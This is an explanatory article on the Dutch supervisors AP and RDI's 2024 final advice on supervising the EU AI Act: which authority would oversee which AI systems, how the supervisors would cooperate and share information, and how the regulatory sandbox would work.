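# The final advice of the Dutch supervisors RDI and AP on supervising the EU AI Act

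## Why did Dutch supervisors write this advice, and what did it have to settle?

On 7 November 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI) sent their government a joint letter on how the Netherlands should supervise the European Union's AI Act. AP vice-chair Monique Verdier and RDI inspector general Angeline van Dijk signed it. The letter, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), was the last in a series of three. The RDI announced it in English as the "Final advice on the supervisory structure for the AI Act".

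The supervisors recommended that product inspectorates also oversee the AI in the products they already inspect. The AP would oversee most other high-risk uses of AI, the prohibited practices and the transparency duties, with exceptions for finance and critical infrastructure. The AP and the RDI would have a statutory task to coordinate all of this supervision.

The letter went to Minister of Economic Affairs Beljaarts, State Secretary for Digitalisation Szabó and State Secretary for Legal Protection Struycken. The stated aim was for the supervisors to resolve the Act's complexity among themselves, so that the companies and public bodies they supervise would not have to deal with it.

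### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI largely as a product. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In *De Europese AI-verordening*, the Dutch law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024) call this something of a second-best choice, because the EU treaties contain no specific power to legislate on AI and the legislator therefore used its power over the internal market to write product safety law. Product safety law requires a particular kind of supervisor, and the Dutch inspectorates that knew how schools or the police used AI had never done that kind of supervision.

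Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. The 2021 proposal contained four and the 2024 text eight:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality;
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion;
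- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, the category below the prohibitions. These requirements include risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, human oversight and robustness. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is by serving as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The second is by being used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these eight areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it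 does not materially influence a decision. According to Meuwese and Wolswinkel, the European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to count as high-risk. They also cite a study in which 18 percent of the sampled systems did.

An outside conformity assessment body checks the AI in Annex I products before sale, as part of assessing the product itself, such as a toy or a lift. For Annex III systems, the provider's own internal check is usually enough. The choice of supervisor therefore matters more for Annex III than for Annex I, because the public supervisor may be the first outsider to examine software that grades pupils or selects job applicants.

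Two further sets of rules apply independently of this division. The first is the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, providers of generative systems must mark the output as artificial, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties also apply to systems that are not high-risk. The second set covers general-purpose AI models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, in a chapter that was not in the 2021 proposal. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, while national authorities in many cases supervise the systems that other companies build on them.

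### What member states could decide

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can investigate systems, demand corrective measures and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them. In serious cases they can have a system withdrawn from the market. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must give them access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. To obtain source code, an authority must give reasons and need the code to judge whether the system conforms. It must also first have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's own material, or found them insufficient.

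Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, the body that designates conformity assessment bodies. Beyond that minimum, the number depends on the country's "organisational needs" under the European Commission's *Article 70*. The authorities must be independent and have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. In the Netherlands, that knowledge was spread over many agencies. The Dutch government had wanted room for several authorities. Meuwese and Wolswinkel report that the Netherlands had pressed during the negotiations for the plural "market surveillance authorities" in the text, which emerged at a parliamentary briefing in May 2024.

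The freedom has limits, and Article 74 contains the main ones:

- **Annex I products.** The authority that already supervises the product under EU law also supervises the AI in it. A member state may appoint another in appropriate circumstances, if it ensures coordination with the existing one.
- **Financial institutions.** The financial supervisor is the default for high-risk AI with a direct connection to financial services. Here too a member state may deviate.
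- **Law enforcement, migration and borders, justice and democratic processes.** The member state must choose the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. Supervision may not affect the independence of the courts.

That left education, employment, public benefits, emergency calls and critical infrastructure largely open, along with the prohibitions and most of the transparency duties.

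Member states also had to list their fundamental rights authorities, the bodies that already enforce EU law on matters such as equal treatment and privacy. These authorities do not enforce the AI Act itself, but under the European Commission's *Article 77* they can demand the documentation of an Annex III system when their own work requires it. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

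The list was due on 2 November 2024, five days before the final advice went out. The first version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the other original dates. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and adopt national rules on penalties. The high-risk rules for Annex III and the transparency duties were to follow on 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for Annex I on 2 August 2027. The revised *Timeline* shows that the EU has since moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The prohibitions would therefore apply for half a year without penalties. The AP, which the supervisors had in mind to enforce them, was not yet a market surveillance authority and had to prepare for the role.

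### The Dutch bodies and their mandate

Many Dutch supervisors already encountered AI in some form. The table lists those that appear repeatedly in the advice, with the relevant part of their existing work.

| Body | Existing work |
|---|---|
| Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) | Data protection; coordination of algorithm supervision |
| Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) | Digital infrastructure and radio equipment |
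| Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machinery |
| Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) | Transport, recreational craft, cableways |
| Netherlands Labour Authority (NLA) | Working conditions, lifts, pressure equipment, professional machinery |
| Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) | Health care and medical devices |
| Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) | Conduct on financial markets |
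| De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) | Banks and insurers |
| Education inspectorate | Schools and other education |
| Justice and Security Inspectorate (IJenV) | Police, migration and related services |
| Inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs (IBTD) | The agencies that levy taxes and pay benefits |
| Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) | Consumer law and the Digital Services Act |
| Dutch Media Authority (CvdM) | Broadcasters and video platforms |
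| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Equal treatment and human rights |

Five of them, the NVWA, ILT, NLA, RDI and IGJ, were already market surveillance authorities for Annex I products. The old division of supervision fitted the new law poorly. The Labour Authority (NLA), for example, had formal market surveillance powers over lifts and industrial machines, but it approached AI in personnel management as a sectoral supervisor, under its existing workplace mandate.

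The ministries asked the AP and the RDI to lead because of their existing roles. The RDI chaired the Working Group on AI Supervision, where supervisors had been preparing for the Act, and the AP coordinated Dutch supervision of algorithms through a separate directorate. Their expertise also matched the two halves of the Act, since the RDI knew technical product supervision and the AP knew the risks of algorithms to fundamental rights.

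The RDI and the AP drafted the advice, which proposed coordinating roles for both of them and most of the new powers for the AP. The involvement of the other supervisors partly answers the concern this raises. They took part in workshops and exchanged memos, and their directors regularly discussed the structure. The Inspectieraad (the council of Dutch inspectorates) and the Algorithm and AI Chamber of the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (a platform on which digital supervisors cooperate) approved each of the three texts. None of the three letters contains a dissent by a named supervisor, but the letters are the supervisors' own account of how they reached agreement.

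The AP, the RDI and 20 other supervisors took part in the second advice, according to the RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly* (June 2024). The final letter refers to "many" supervisors without giving a number.

### From two options to one structure

The first interim advice, AP and RDI's *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), dates from 7 November 2023, a month before the EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the AP, signed it with Van Dijk. The Inspectieraad had approved it on 17 October and the Algorithm and AI Chamber on 26 October. For products the supervisors saw little reason to change anything: the five existing authorities could take on the AI as well. (The letter calls the product list Annex II, its number in the draft Act at the time.)

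The main difficulty was deciding who would supervise the uses in Annex III. The supervisors expected its eight areas to contain some 25 to 30 specific uses, most of them not covered by the five product authorities. They set out two options. The government could give the formal power in each area to the "nearest" sectoral supervisor, such as the education inspectorate for AI in schools, which might mean changing that supervisor's role and scope. Or it could give the power to one broad market surveillance authority, which would draw on the sectoral supervisors' knowledge.

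The choice could differ by area, but the supervisors noted that the Netherlands would need a broad authority in any case, for areas such as access to public services that did not fall under a single sectoral supervisor. That favoured using the broad authority for other areas too, since every sectoral supervisor appointed alongside it would be another organisation to equip for the same kind of work. Sectoral bodies also had yet to judge whether market surveillance suited their mission, and some product authorities wondered whether the companies and applications involved were too different from those they knew.

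The supervisors had hoped to follow up in the first quarter of 2024, but the second interim advice came out on 16 May, after the Chamber approved it on 25 April and the Inspectieraad on 1 May. By then they had gone through Annex III category by category, drawing up a sheet of considerations for each and mapping the aims, mandate and powers of every supervisor involved. They concluded that sectoral designation was not the obvious choice in most areas, mainly because market surveillance also covers providers outside the sector. They chose the AP as the broad authority, with the AFM and DNB supervising financial services and the RDI and ILT supervising critical infrastructure.

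The second advice also recommended that the AP supervise compliance with the prohibitions, and that the AP and the Institute for Human Rights serve as fundamental rights authorities. It recommended that the AP and the RDI coordinate the regulatory sandbox, where developers can test an AI system under supervisors' guidance.

This left several questions for the final advice, which the Inspectieraad approved on 8 October 2024 and the Algorithm and AI Chamber on 17 October. In it, the supervisors worked out the arrangements for Annex I, the designation of conformity assessment bodies, the transparency duties and the national role in supervising general-purpose AI. They also addressed how the AP would work with inspectorates that know a sector well but have no formal place in the Act's system of market surveillance. The choice of a broad authority had made this problem more pressing, and the supervisors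 wanted a legal basis for cooperation agreements and for sharing information. The Commission sent member states an explanatory note on Article 77 at the end of September, too late for AP and RDI to take it into account.

The supervisors could not give themselves any of these powers. That required an implementing act, which was still a draft in April 2026, and the ministers could adopt the advice in part or not at all. In May 2024 the supervisors said that they could take on new tasks only with enough money and staff, and they repeated this in November. They explicitly extended this condition to the sectoral bodies that would receive no new powers under the Act.

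## Which supervisor would oversee which AI systems?

The supervisors proposed eight market surveillance authorities: the five existing product authorities (NVWA, NLA, ILT, RDI and IGJ) and three new ones, the AP, the AFM and DNB. The right-hand column of the table lists bodies that would contribute under their existing mandates.

| Part of the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | Others involved |
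|---|---|---|
| **Annex I: products** | | |
| Toys, gas appliances | NVWA | |
| Machinery, personal protective equipment | NVWA (consumer), NLA (professional) | |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | NLA | |
| Recreational craft, cableways | ILT | |
| Radio equipment | RDI | |
| Medical devices, in vitro diagnostics | IGJ | |
| **Annex III: areas of use** | | |
| 1. Biometrics | AP | RDI |
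| 2. Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | |
| 3. Education | AP | Education inspectorate |
| 4. Employment | AP | NLA |
| 5a. Public benefits and services | AP | IBTD, NLA |
| 5b–c. Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB (financial services), AP (other) | |
| 5d. Emergency calls | AP | IGJ, IJenV |
| 6–7. Law enforcement; migration and borders | AP | IJenV |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | AP, with a reservation on courts | |
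| **Prohibited practices** | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions | ACM, IJenV |
| **Transparency duties** | AP; AFM and DNB for most duties of financial institutions | ACM, CvdM |

The Annex III entries and most of those on prohibited practices date from May 2024. AP and RDI added the rest in November.

### Products

For Annex I the supervisors kept the existing division, product by product, which limits the number of inspectorates that examine one product.

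A manufacturer would keep its familiar inspectorate but may have to deal with others as well. Suppose a company sells a doll that talks with children. If the doll's AI counts as high-risk under the toy rules, the NVWA would supervise it. The AP would oversee the duty to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and the ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities. If the doll connects over Wi-Fi, it is also radio equipment, which is the RDI's field.

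The supervisors expected some high-risk systems to cut across product laws or inspectorates' domains in this way. They wanted the RDI to take responsibility for these systems and to have the legal power to do so. It would consult the authorities concerned, and might enforce the rules itself or together with them. The supervisors left the details for later. The RDI would also help inspectorates that lacked specialist knowledge of AI, and raise problems that nobody else had taken up. Each inspectorate would still need to know enough to judge the effects of AI in its own field.

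AP and RDI give one example that their division of supervision does not resolve. The NLA would supervise machines for professional use, but if the AI in such a machine fails and the machine produces unsafe food, the NVWA, which oversees food safety, also has an interest. The supervisors wrote that it was not yet clear who would be responsible under the machinery rules. They gave each formal power to the authority whose existing task was roughly the closest, which works less well when a fault in one inspectorate's field causes harm in another's. The RDI's power over cross-domain cases might settle the question, but the supervisors did not apply it to this example, and neither food nor industrial machinery is part of the RDI's existing work.

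The supervisors also could not estimate how much work Annex I would bring. They did not know how many companies each inspectorate would have to oversee, because the product laws and the AI Act use different terms for the companies in the supply chain.

Section B of Annex I lists eight sets of rules on transport, including railways and aviation. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products covered by these rules, but the Commission can add them to later transport rules. The ILT would then supervise nearly all of these areas. The supervisors still had to find out whether a suitable authority existed for civil aviation security.

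### The bodies that check products before sale

Ministries, or inspectorates acting on their behalf, designated the conformity assessment bodies for Annex I products, and the supervisors recommended keeping this arrangement. An organisation that already tests lifts and wants to test the AI in them would apply to the same authority as before. A new organisation that wants to work under one of the existing product laws would also apply to the existing authority for that law. The notifying authority could have the Dutch Accreditation Council (Raad voor Accreditatie) assess applicants.

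The RDI would handle requests for designation under the AI Act alone, and for designations that covered several product laws or went beyond Annex I. In other cases it could advise the notifying authority on the AI requirements. The supervisors called this a *bezemfunctie* ("broom function") because the RDI would cover what the others did not handle. They wanted a uniform approach because separate authorities could otherwise apply different standards to the same AI expertise.

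In a letter to parliament of 20 April 2026, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) wrote that a minister always holds the formal power for each product. For example, the Minister of Health holds it for toys and medical devices, and the Minister of Social Affairs for lifts. Inspectorate officials usually do the work.

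Biometrics is the only area in Annex III that needs a notifying authority, because in the other seven areas the provider's own assessment is enough. The government proposed the Minister of Economic Affairs for this role, with RDI staff doing the work. This fits the supervisors' advice that the RDI handle applications outside Annex I. The draft implementing act, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, makes an exception for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, because the AI Act has a separate procedure for them.

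### Why the AP would supervise most of Annex III

The education inspectorate sees how schools use AI, and the Labour Authority sees how AI affects the workplace. The RDI and AP recognised the value of that knowledge, but their main objection to appointing sectoral bodies concerned providers outside each sector.

Market surveillance covers providers, importers, distributors and deployers, so in education it includes the companies that sell grading software as well as the schools that use it. The authority must be able to have a system taken off the market. It also needs broad expertise in fundamental rights, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection, whereas a sectoral supervisor deals mainly with the rights at stake in its own field. If sectoral inspectorates did this work, each would have to widen its remit and build up its own AI expertise, so the Netherlands would pay for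 the same preparation several times.

These reasons do not apply equally to every inspectorate. The NLA and the IGJ already had product surveillance powers, so a lack of them could not be an objection. The stronger objections to the NLA were that different companies make recruitment software and lifts, and that recruitment software can discriminate, which is a different kind of risk from a lift falling.

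The AP was new to this kind of product supervision. The second interim advice acknowledges that the work differs from data protection supervision, and the AP planned to keep the new task separately recognisable within its organisation. In this respect it had no advantage over the education inspectorate, but it did have experience with developers and users of algorithms in many sectors. In the RDI's announcement of June 2024, AP chair Aleid Wolfsen said that companies often develop AI for more than one sector, so a single authority can keep an overview.

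The sectoral supervisors also stood to gain. An inspectorate that finds a problem with an AI system at one school can act against that school, while a market surveillance authority can act against the system wherever schools use it. Acting against a system can disrupt teaching, which is one reason the supervisors wanted agreements on cooperation.

The AP was the obvious candidate to supervise AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, because the Act restricts the choice of supervisor in these areas and the AP already supervised data protection. The same restriction applies to biometric systems for law enforcement. IJenV would continue to supervise police use of AI under its own mandate.

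The AP's expertise fits emergency calls less well. AI that ranks calls or dispatches ambulances can treat people unequally, but the supervisors stressed that a wrong ranking also endangers the caller's health. They recommended the AP as supervisor and asked for close cooperation with the IGJ and IJenV.

The RDI and AP advised that the AP oversee AI systems in the whole area of justice and democratic processes, but they made a reservation about the courts because they had not yet explored what protecting judicial independence would mean in practice. The government later chose judicial authorities to oversee the courts' own systems.

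### The exceptions: infrastructure and finance

Critical infrastructure was the only area of Annex III where existing product authorities already supervised much of the sector. The ILT would usually supervise AI in road traffic and water supply, while the RDI would usually supervise AI in digital infrastructure and the supply of gas, heating and electricity. Each would stay within its existing field even if a product strictly belonged to one of the other's categories, and they would consult each other on borderline cases. They still had to look at possible links with the mining supervisor SodM and the nuclear safety authority ANVS.

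The supervisors also pointed out that the Act defines critical infrastructure differently from two EU directives, NIS2 on cybersecurity and CER on the resilience of critical entities. As a result, AI could be used in some infrastructure that normally counts as critical without meeting the high-risk requirements. The supervisors wanted to decide with the ministries how to deal with this when drafting the implementing act.

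In finance, the RDI and AP had a practical reason to follow the Act's default and recommend the existing financial supervisors. On some points, the Act treats a financial institution as compliant if it follows financial supervision rules. If the AP supervised banks' AI, it would have to judge whether banks follow those rules or rely on another authority's judgment. The RDI and AP concluded that the two sets of rules could work well together only if the same authorities applied both.

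The AFM and DNB would supervise a bank's use of AI to assess whether someone can repay a loan. If the same bank used AI to select job applicants, the AP would supervise that use, because recruitment is not directly connected to a financial service.

The advice does not divide the work between the AFM and DNB. The draft implementing act names both and leaves the division to a ministerial regulation. In response to the draft, the Dutch banking association NVB asked for clearer roles, and the AFM (2026) objected to the proposed division of powers.

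The supervisors suggested that the AP oversee credit checks outside financial services, such as when an energy company scores new customers before giving them a contract.

It is harder to say which supervisor would oversee a scoring system that a data company develops and a bank uses. The supervisors left the exact boundary for the AFM and DNB to work out. Under the draft act, the ministerial regulation would set that boundary by category of operator, which includes both providers and deployers, so the data company and the bank could have different supervisors for the same system.

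### Prohibited practices

Most of the prohibitions concern uses closely related to the high-risk uses in Annex III. The ban on sorting people by biometric data, for example, is related to the high-risk uses of biometrics. The supervisors wanted the same authority to oversee the prohibitions and the related high-risk uses, which in most cases meant the AP. The ban on scraping facial images also overlaps with data protection law, which the AP already enforced.

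The prohibitions on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and social scoring are less closely linked to Annex III. The supervisors argued that the AP should oversee these remaining prohibitions too, because the practices relate to privacy and surveillance and because this would be more efficient. Consumer law and the Digital Services Act already cover some of the same conduct, particularly manipulation. The ACM enforces both, so the supervisors asked for close coordination between the ACM and the AP.

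In May 2024, the RDI and AP said the AFM could conceivably have a role in supervising AI at financial institutions. In November, they recommended that it supervise the bans on manipulation and exploitation at those institutions. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat later explained that the AFM already enforces rules intended to stop financial institutions from manipulating or exploiting consumers.

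A court or an independent administrative authority has to authorise police use of real-time biometric identification. The supervisors noted that the relationship between this authorisation and the AP's supervision still needed attention.

### Transparency duties

The supervisors considered dividing the transparency duties like the high-risk systems, with each authority enforcing them in its own product groups or areas of use. They rejected this because many of the systems concerned are not high-risk, and others serve several areas. This division would still have required another authority for the rest. The duties also differ in purpose from the high-risk rules, which require companies to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The transparency duties protect trust in information by requiring that people be told what they are seeing or whom they are dealing with.

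A municipal chatbot that answers residents' questions about passports and waste collection is an example of a system that the advice would leave to the AP. This use is not high-risk, but the provider must make sure that residents know they are dealing with AI, and the AP would check this. If the municipality had the chatbot assess who qualifies for a benefit, it could become high-risk under Annex III. The AP would remain the market surveillance authority, but the IBTD and the NLA would also be involved.

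From December 2027, certain organisations must also carry out a test before using a high-risk system. Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt* that the AP has already urged them to prepare.

The supervisors chose the AP partly because of its planned role under Annex III, and partly because the duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation lies close to data protection law. For financial institutions, the AFM and DNB would supervise the duties on chatbots, generated content and deepfakes, and the AP would keep the duty on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

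The ACM and the media authority CvdM also have an interest in AI-generated content. The ACM supervises online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and labels on such content can help against disinformation there. It also enforces consumer law, which may apply when an AI system deals directly with a customer. The CvdM checks whether video platforms protect minors and act against incitement to hatred, and the duty to disclose deepfakes could supplement those rules. The RDI and AP did not propose market surveillance powers for the ACM or the CvdM, but wanted both to decide with the AP how best to tackle a given problem.

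In some cases the European Commission's AI Office takes the place of the national authority. It can supervise a chatbot directly if the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. When a different company builds the chatbot, the national authority can request information about the model or ask the AI Office to investigate it. The supervisors considered this national role important because the AI Office has little or no authority over some open-source models and there are too many models for it to check all of them.

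### Fundamental rights authorities

The supervisors wanted the list of fundamental rights authorities to include at least the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for its work on fundamental rights in general, including equal treatment, and the AP, for its work on data protection. Documentation from a system's provider could help them investigate an organisation that uses the system. For example, if an employer's recruitment software appeared to disadvantage women, the Institute could ask for the developer's documentation. Such access is particularly important for systems that meet the Act's requirements but still endanger fundamental rights, for which the Act has a separate procedure.

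By April 2026, the government's list also included the procurator general at the Supreme Court, the president of the Council of State's administrative law division, and the boards of two specialised appeal courts.

The AP would have two roles under the Act, as a market surveillance authority and as a fundamental rights authority. It could therefore both make and receive the same request for a technical test of an AI system. The supervisors noted that the AP would have to account for the division between these roles in its internal organisation.

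## How would the supervisors work together?

The same AI system can fall under three kinds of supervisor. For example, if secondary schools use software to assess their pupils, the AP would supervise the software as market surveillance authority. The education inspectorate would look at how schools use it, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could investigate whether it disadvantages certain pupils. Each body applies its own law, and a measure by one can interfere with another's work.

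The AI Act and the general EU regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, contain principles for cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities. But these rules largely exclude sectoral supervisors such as the education inspectorate, even though the proposed division of tasks relies on their knowledge. AP and RDI therefore wanted a compulsory national structure, based in Dutch law, for cooperating and exchanging information.

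### A recall in secondary schools

The final advice gives an example in which nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk system to assess pupils' performance. The system turns out not to meet the Act's product requirements and may discriminate as a result. The market surveillance authority can then instruct the producer to recall and repair the system, and can restrict its sale and use in the meantime.

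From that moment, schools across the country can no longer use the system to assess their pupils. The system may discriminate, which is a reason to act quickly, but schools also need time to deal with the disruption. The AP would know what is wrong with the system, but the inspectorate is better placed to judge whether teachers could take over the marking for a few weeks. AP and RDI wanted the AP and the inspectorate to design the measure together, so that the harm stops and teaching can continue.

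The AP and the inspectorate would have to agree beforehand when the AP gives notice of a planned measure and how they consult each other about it, because this is difficult to arrange once a recall has begun. They would also have to agree how to choose between the AP acting against the provider and the inspectorate acting against a school, for instance one that relies on the system's scores without checking them. In the second interim advice, the supervisors wrote that this choice should depend on each body's mandate, the instruments it has and whether intervention is desirable.

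The inspectorate would also contribute before anything goes wrong. It could report problems it sees in schools to the AP, and it would have a say in the priorities for market surveillance. The supervisors wanted regular contact for this, both between inspectors and between the heads of the organisations.

### One agreement, with additions

The AP and RDI recommended that the implementing act provide a broad legal basis for one multilateral cooperation agreement on AI supervision. Supervisors that work together on a specific use of AI could add bilateral agreements. The AP and the education inspectorate, for example, could make their own arrangements for schools without negotiating them with DNB or the NVWA.

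The supervisors wanted the general agreement to cover:

- when and how they inform each other about AI incidents, signs of risk and running investigations;
- what they do when several of them have powers in the same case;
- how they interpret the Act's terms and advise each other;
- how they deal with disagreements about an intervention;
- practical matters, where they need them, such as funding, staff and the use of each other's research facilities.

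For companies and public bodies, such an agreement could prevent duplicate requests for information and an unnecessary accumulation of measures.

The supervisors planned to practise with cases before settling on a form of cooperation. They also wanted to find out whether existing forums, such as the Inspectieraad, could host the necessary consultation, because a new forum might duplicate those forums' work. They would amend the agreement over time by consensus.

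The draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* makes part of this cooperation compulsory. Market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities must agree on a cooperation protocol and publish it in the government gazette. The protocol must include arrangements for interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. Fundamental rights authorities must also make agreements with each other and with the market surveillance and notifying authorities, as far as their tasks under the Act require.

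The draft's compulsory protocol does not include sectoral supervisors, even though the AP and RDI had asked for a firm legal basis mainly for the sake of these supervisors. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the government's letter to parliament about the draft, calls agreements with sectoral supervisors an obvious step because supervision also requires knowledge of the context in which a system operates. The AP and the education inspectorate could still make an agreement voluntarily.

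### Sharing information

Supervisors can coordinate a recall only if the law allows them to tell each other what they have found. The AP and RDI asked for a broad legal basis for all supervisors involved to share necessary information, and asked that legal obstacles be removed where possible. The AP could then exchange warnings with IJenV and the education inspectorate. The supervisors would still have to protect personal data, trade secrets and intellectual property.

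In financial supervision, the AFM and DNB face stricter legal limits on sharing data, and the supervisors wanted the new legal basis to take account of these limits. Suppose DNB finds a fault in a bank's credit scoring software, and an energy company uses software from the same supplier. The AP would supervise the energy company's use, but DNB might not be free to tell the AP everything it knows. The advice does not work out how the supervisors should handle such a case.

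The draft *Uitvoeringswet* makes it easiest for market surveillance and notifying authorities to share information with each other. They may exchange information they obtained while implementing the AI Act if another authority needs it for a task under the Act. For exchanges with other supervisors, a ministerial regulation must first name the bodies on both sides. A market surveillance authority could then share information only if the recipient needs it for a statutory task related to AI. Bodies that investigate criminal offences could also receive information in this way. The use of this route by the AP and the education inspectorate therefore depends on a regulation that the minister still has to adopt.

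### Who coordinates, and who decides?

AP and RDI recommended that they jointly carry out a statutory coordinating task to promote a consistent interpretation of the Act and make good use of scarce supervisory capacity. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Final opinion on supervision of AI* (2024), the press release on the advice, the two would support and advise other supervisors as experts and help them cooperate. They would also set up and guide the drafting of the cooperation agreement.

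The first interim advice had already limited the coordinators' role. It linked the RDI mainly to products and the AP to Annex III, but the competent market surveillance authority would take the lead whenever it used its powers under the Act. Coordination could not reduce a supervisor's final responsibility for its own tasks. The RDI would receive a separate power over products that cross domains, but otherwise the coordinators would have to rely on consultation and expertise.

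Two supervisors may disagree about what to do. For example, the AP might want to recall the assessment system immediately, while the inspectorate wants schools to finish their examinations first. The AP would have the power to order the recall, so it could go ahead if consultation failed. If only the inspectorate wanted a recall, it could act against schools under its own mandate but could not make the provider withdraw the system.

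AP and RDI wanted the multilateral agreement to set out how the supervisors would handle such disagreements. It could require timely notice of planned measures and consultation about them, and include a method for resolving differences. AP and RDI did not specify that method or propose a body with the final say. The supervisors would therefore have to agree first on the procedure and then on the case itself.

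One reason for this restraint is that the Act requires market surveillance authorities to be independent, which would be hard to reconcile with an arbiter that could overrule them. Another is that the supervisors differ in legal status, since the AP is an independent authority while many inspectorates work under a minister. AP and RDI wrote that the legal basis had to take account of these differences. They had warned in the second interim advice that cooperation could raise constitutional questions.

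The arrangement is weakest for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The AP would supervise most of them, so it would be a party to many of the disagreements it is supposed to help resolve as coordinator. The RDI could mediate in such cases, but the advice gives it no power to impose a solution.

The draft *Uitvoeringswet* does not change this. It assigns coordination to the AP and the Minister of Economic Affairs, for whom the RDI does the work, and requires them to record their arrangements in a protocol of their own. The minister could also adopt policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on cooperation and the sandbox, except for high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement and migration. But policy rules are general, and the draft has no procedure for settling a dispute between supervisors about a particular case. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk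 overleg* (2026), a set of written questions from the lower house, the party JA21 asked which supervisor would lead when powers overlap and how disputes would be settled.

### General-purpose AI and the European bodies

Coordination would also help national authorities deal with general-purpose AI models, which they will often find inside the systems they inspect. For example, the IGJ might examine a medical device built on a language model while the AP examines recruitment software built on the same model. Both would need to understand the model and the rules that apply to it.

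AP and RDI therefore proposed to coordinate the development of this expertise. They would help other market surveillance authorities with questions about general-purpose AI, and share what one authority learns in its sector with the rest. They had not yet decided whether to do all the work jointly, divide it by subject (for instance between Annex I and Annex III), or combine the two approaches.

They also wanted to build expertise on systemic risks, the large-scale risks that these models can pose to society. They argued that the effects of building such models into other systems appear first at national level, where supervisors can notice and investigate them. A single authority sees only part of those effects, so someone has to combine the findings and discuss them with the AI Office.

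A company that builds a system on another company's model can complain that the model's provider is breaking the rules. If such a complaint reaches the Dutch contact point, the supervisors want to forward it to the AI Office. They asked the ministries to find out whether forwarding these complaints requires a separate basis in Dutch law.

The European AI Board, which represents the member states, helps ensure that countries apply the Act consistently. AP and RDI recommended a national secretariat to prepare and coordinate the Dutch contribution to the Board. They would run the secretariat on behalf of all supervisors. Every market surveillance authority and the sectoral supervisors would take part in the Board and its subgroups where appropriate. AP and RDI wanted the secretariat to have a legal basis so that this involvement would not depend on goodwill.

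When they gave their advice, the supervisors did not yet know how the Board would relate to its subgroups, including the one for market surveillance authorities. The draft *Uitvoeringswet* requires the AP and the minister to contribute to consistent implementation within the EU, but its provisions on coordination do not mention a secretariat.

### The regulatory sandbox

For the regulatory sandbox, the AP and RDI recommended that, under their overall coordination, one competent authority closely involved with the system lead each test. If a company wanted to test software for assessing pupils, the AP would be the logical choice to lead.

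Under this arrangement, the authority that may later supervise the system could take decisions during the test. Advice from a body that has no say once the product is on the market would be less useful to a company. Other supervisors could also take part, and the coordinators would ask all of them at the start of every project whether they wanted to. That way, the education inspectorate could point out problems before schools bought the software.

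After the final advice, the AP and the RDI developed the sandbox plan further in a proposal published in March 2025, and the AP expected the sandbox to start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Koekkoek* (2025), the members of parliament Kathmann and Koekkoek stressed that start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies needed early clarity about the rules.

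Under the draft *Uitvoeringswet*, the market surveillance authorities set up the sandbox jointly, and each handles the systems it would supervise on the market. If several authorities are competent, any of them can admit the system after informing the others. The minister can decide where companies must apply, but the draft does not require a single leader for each project. The AP would advise on applications that involve the further use of personal data under a special provision of the AI Act. Authorities may limit the capacity they make available and must refuse applications that exceed it.

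### Open points and the condition on resources

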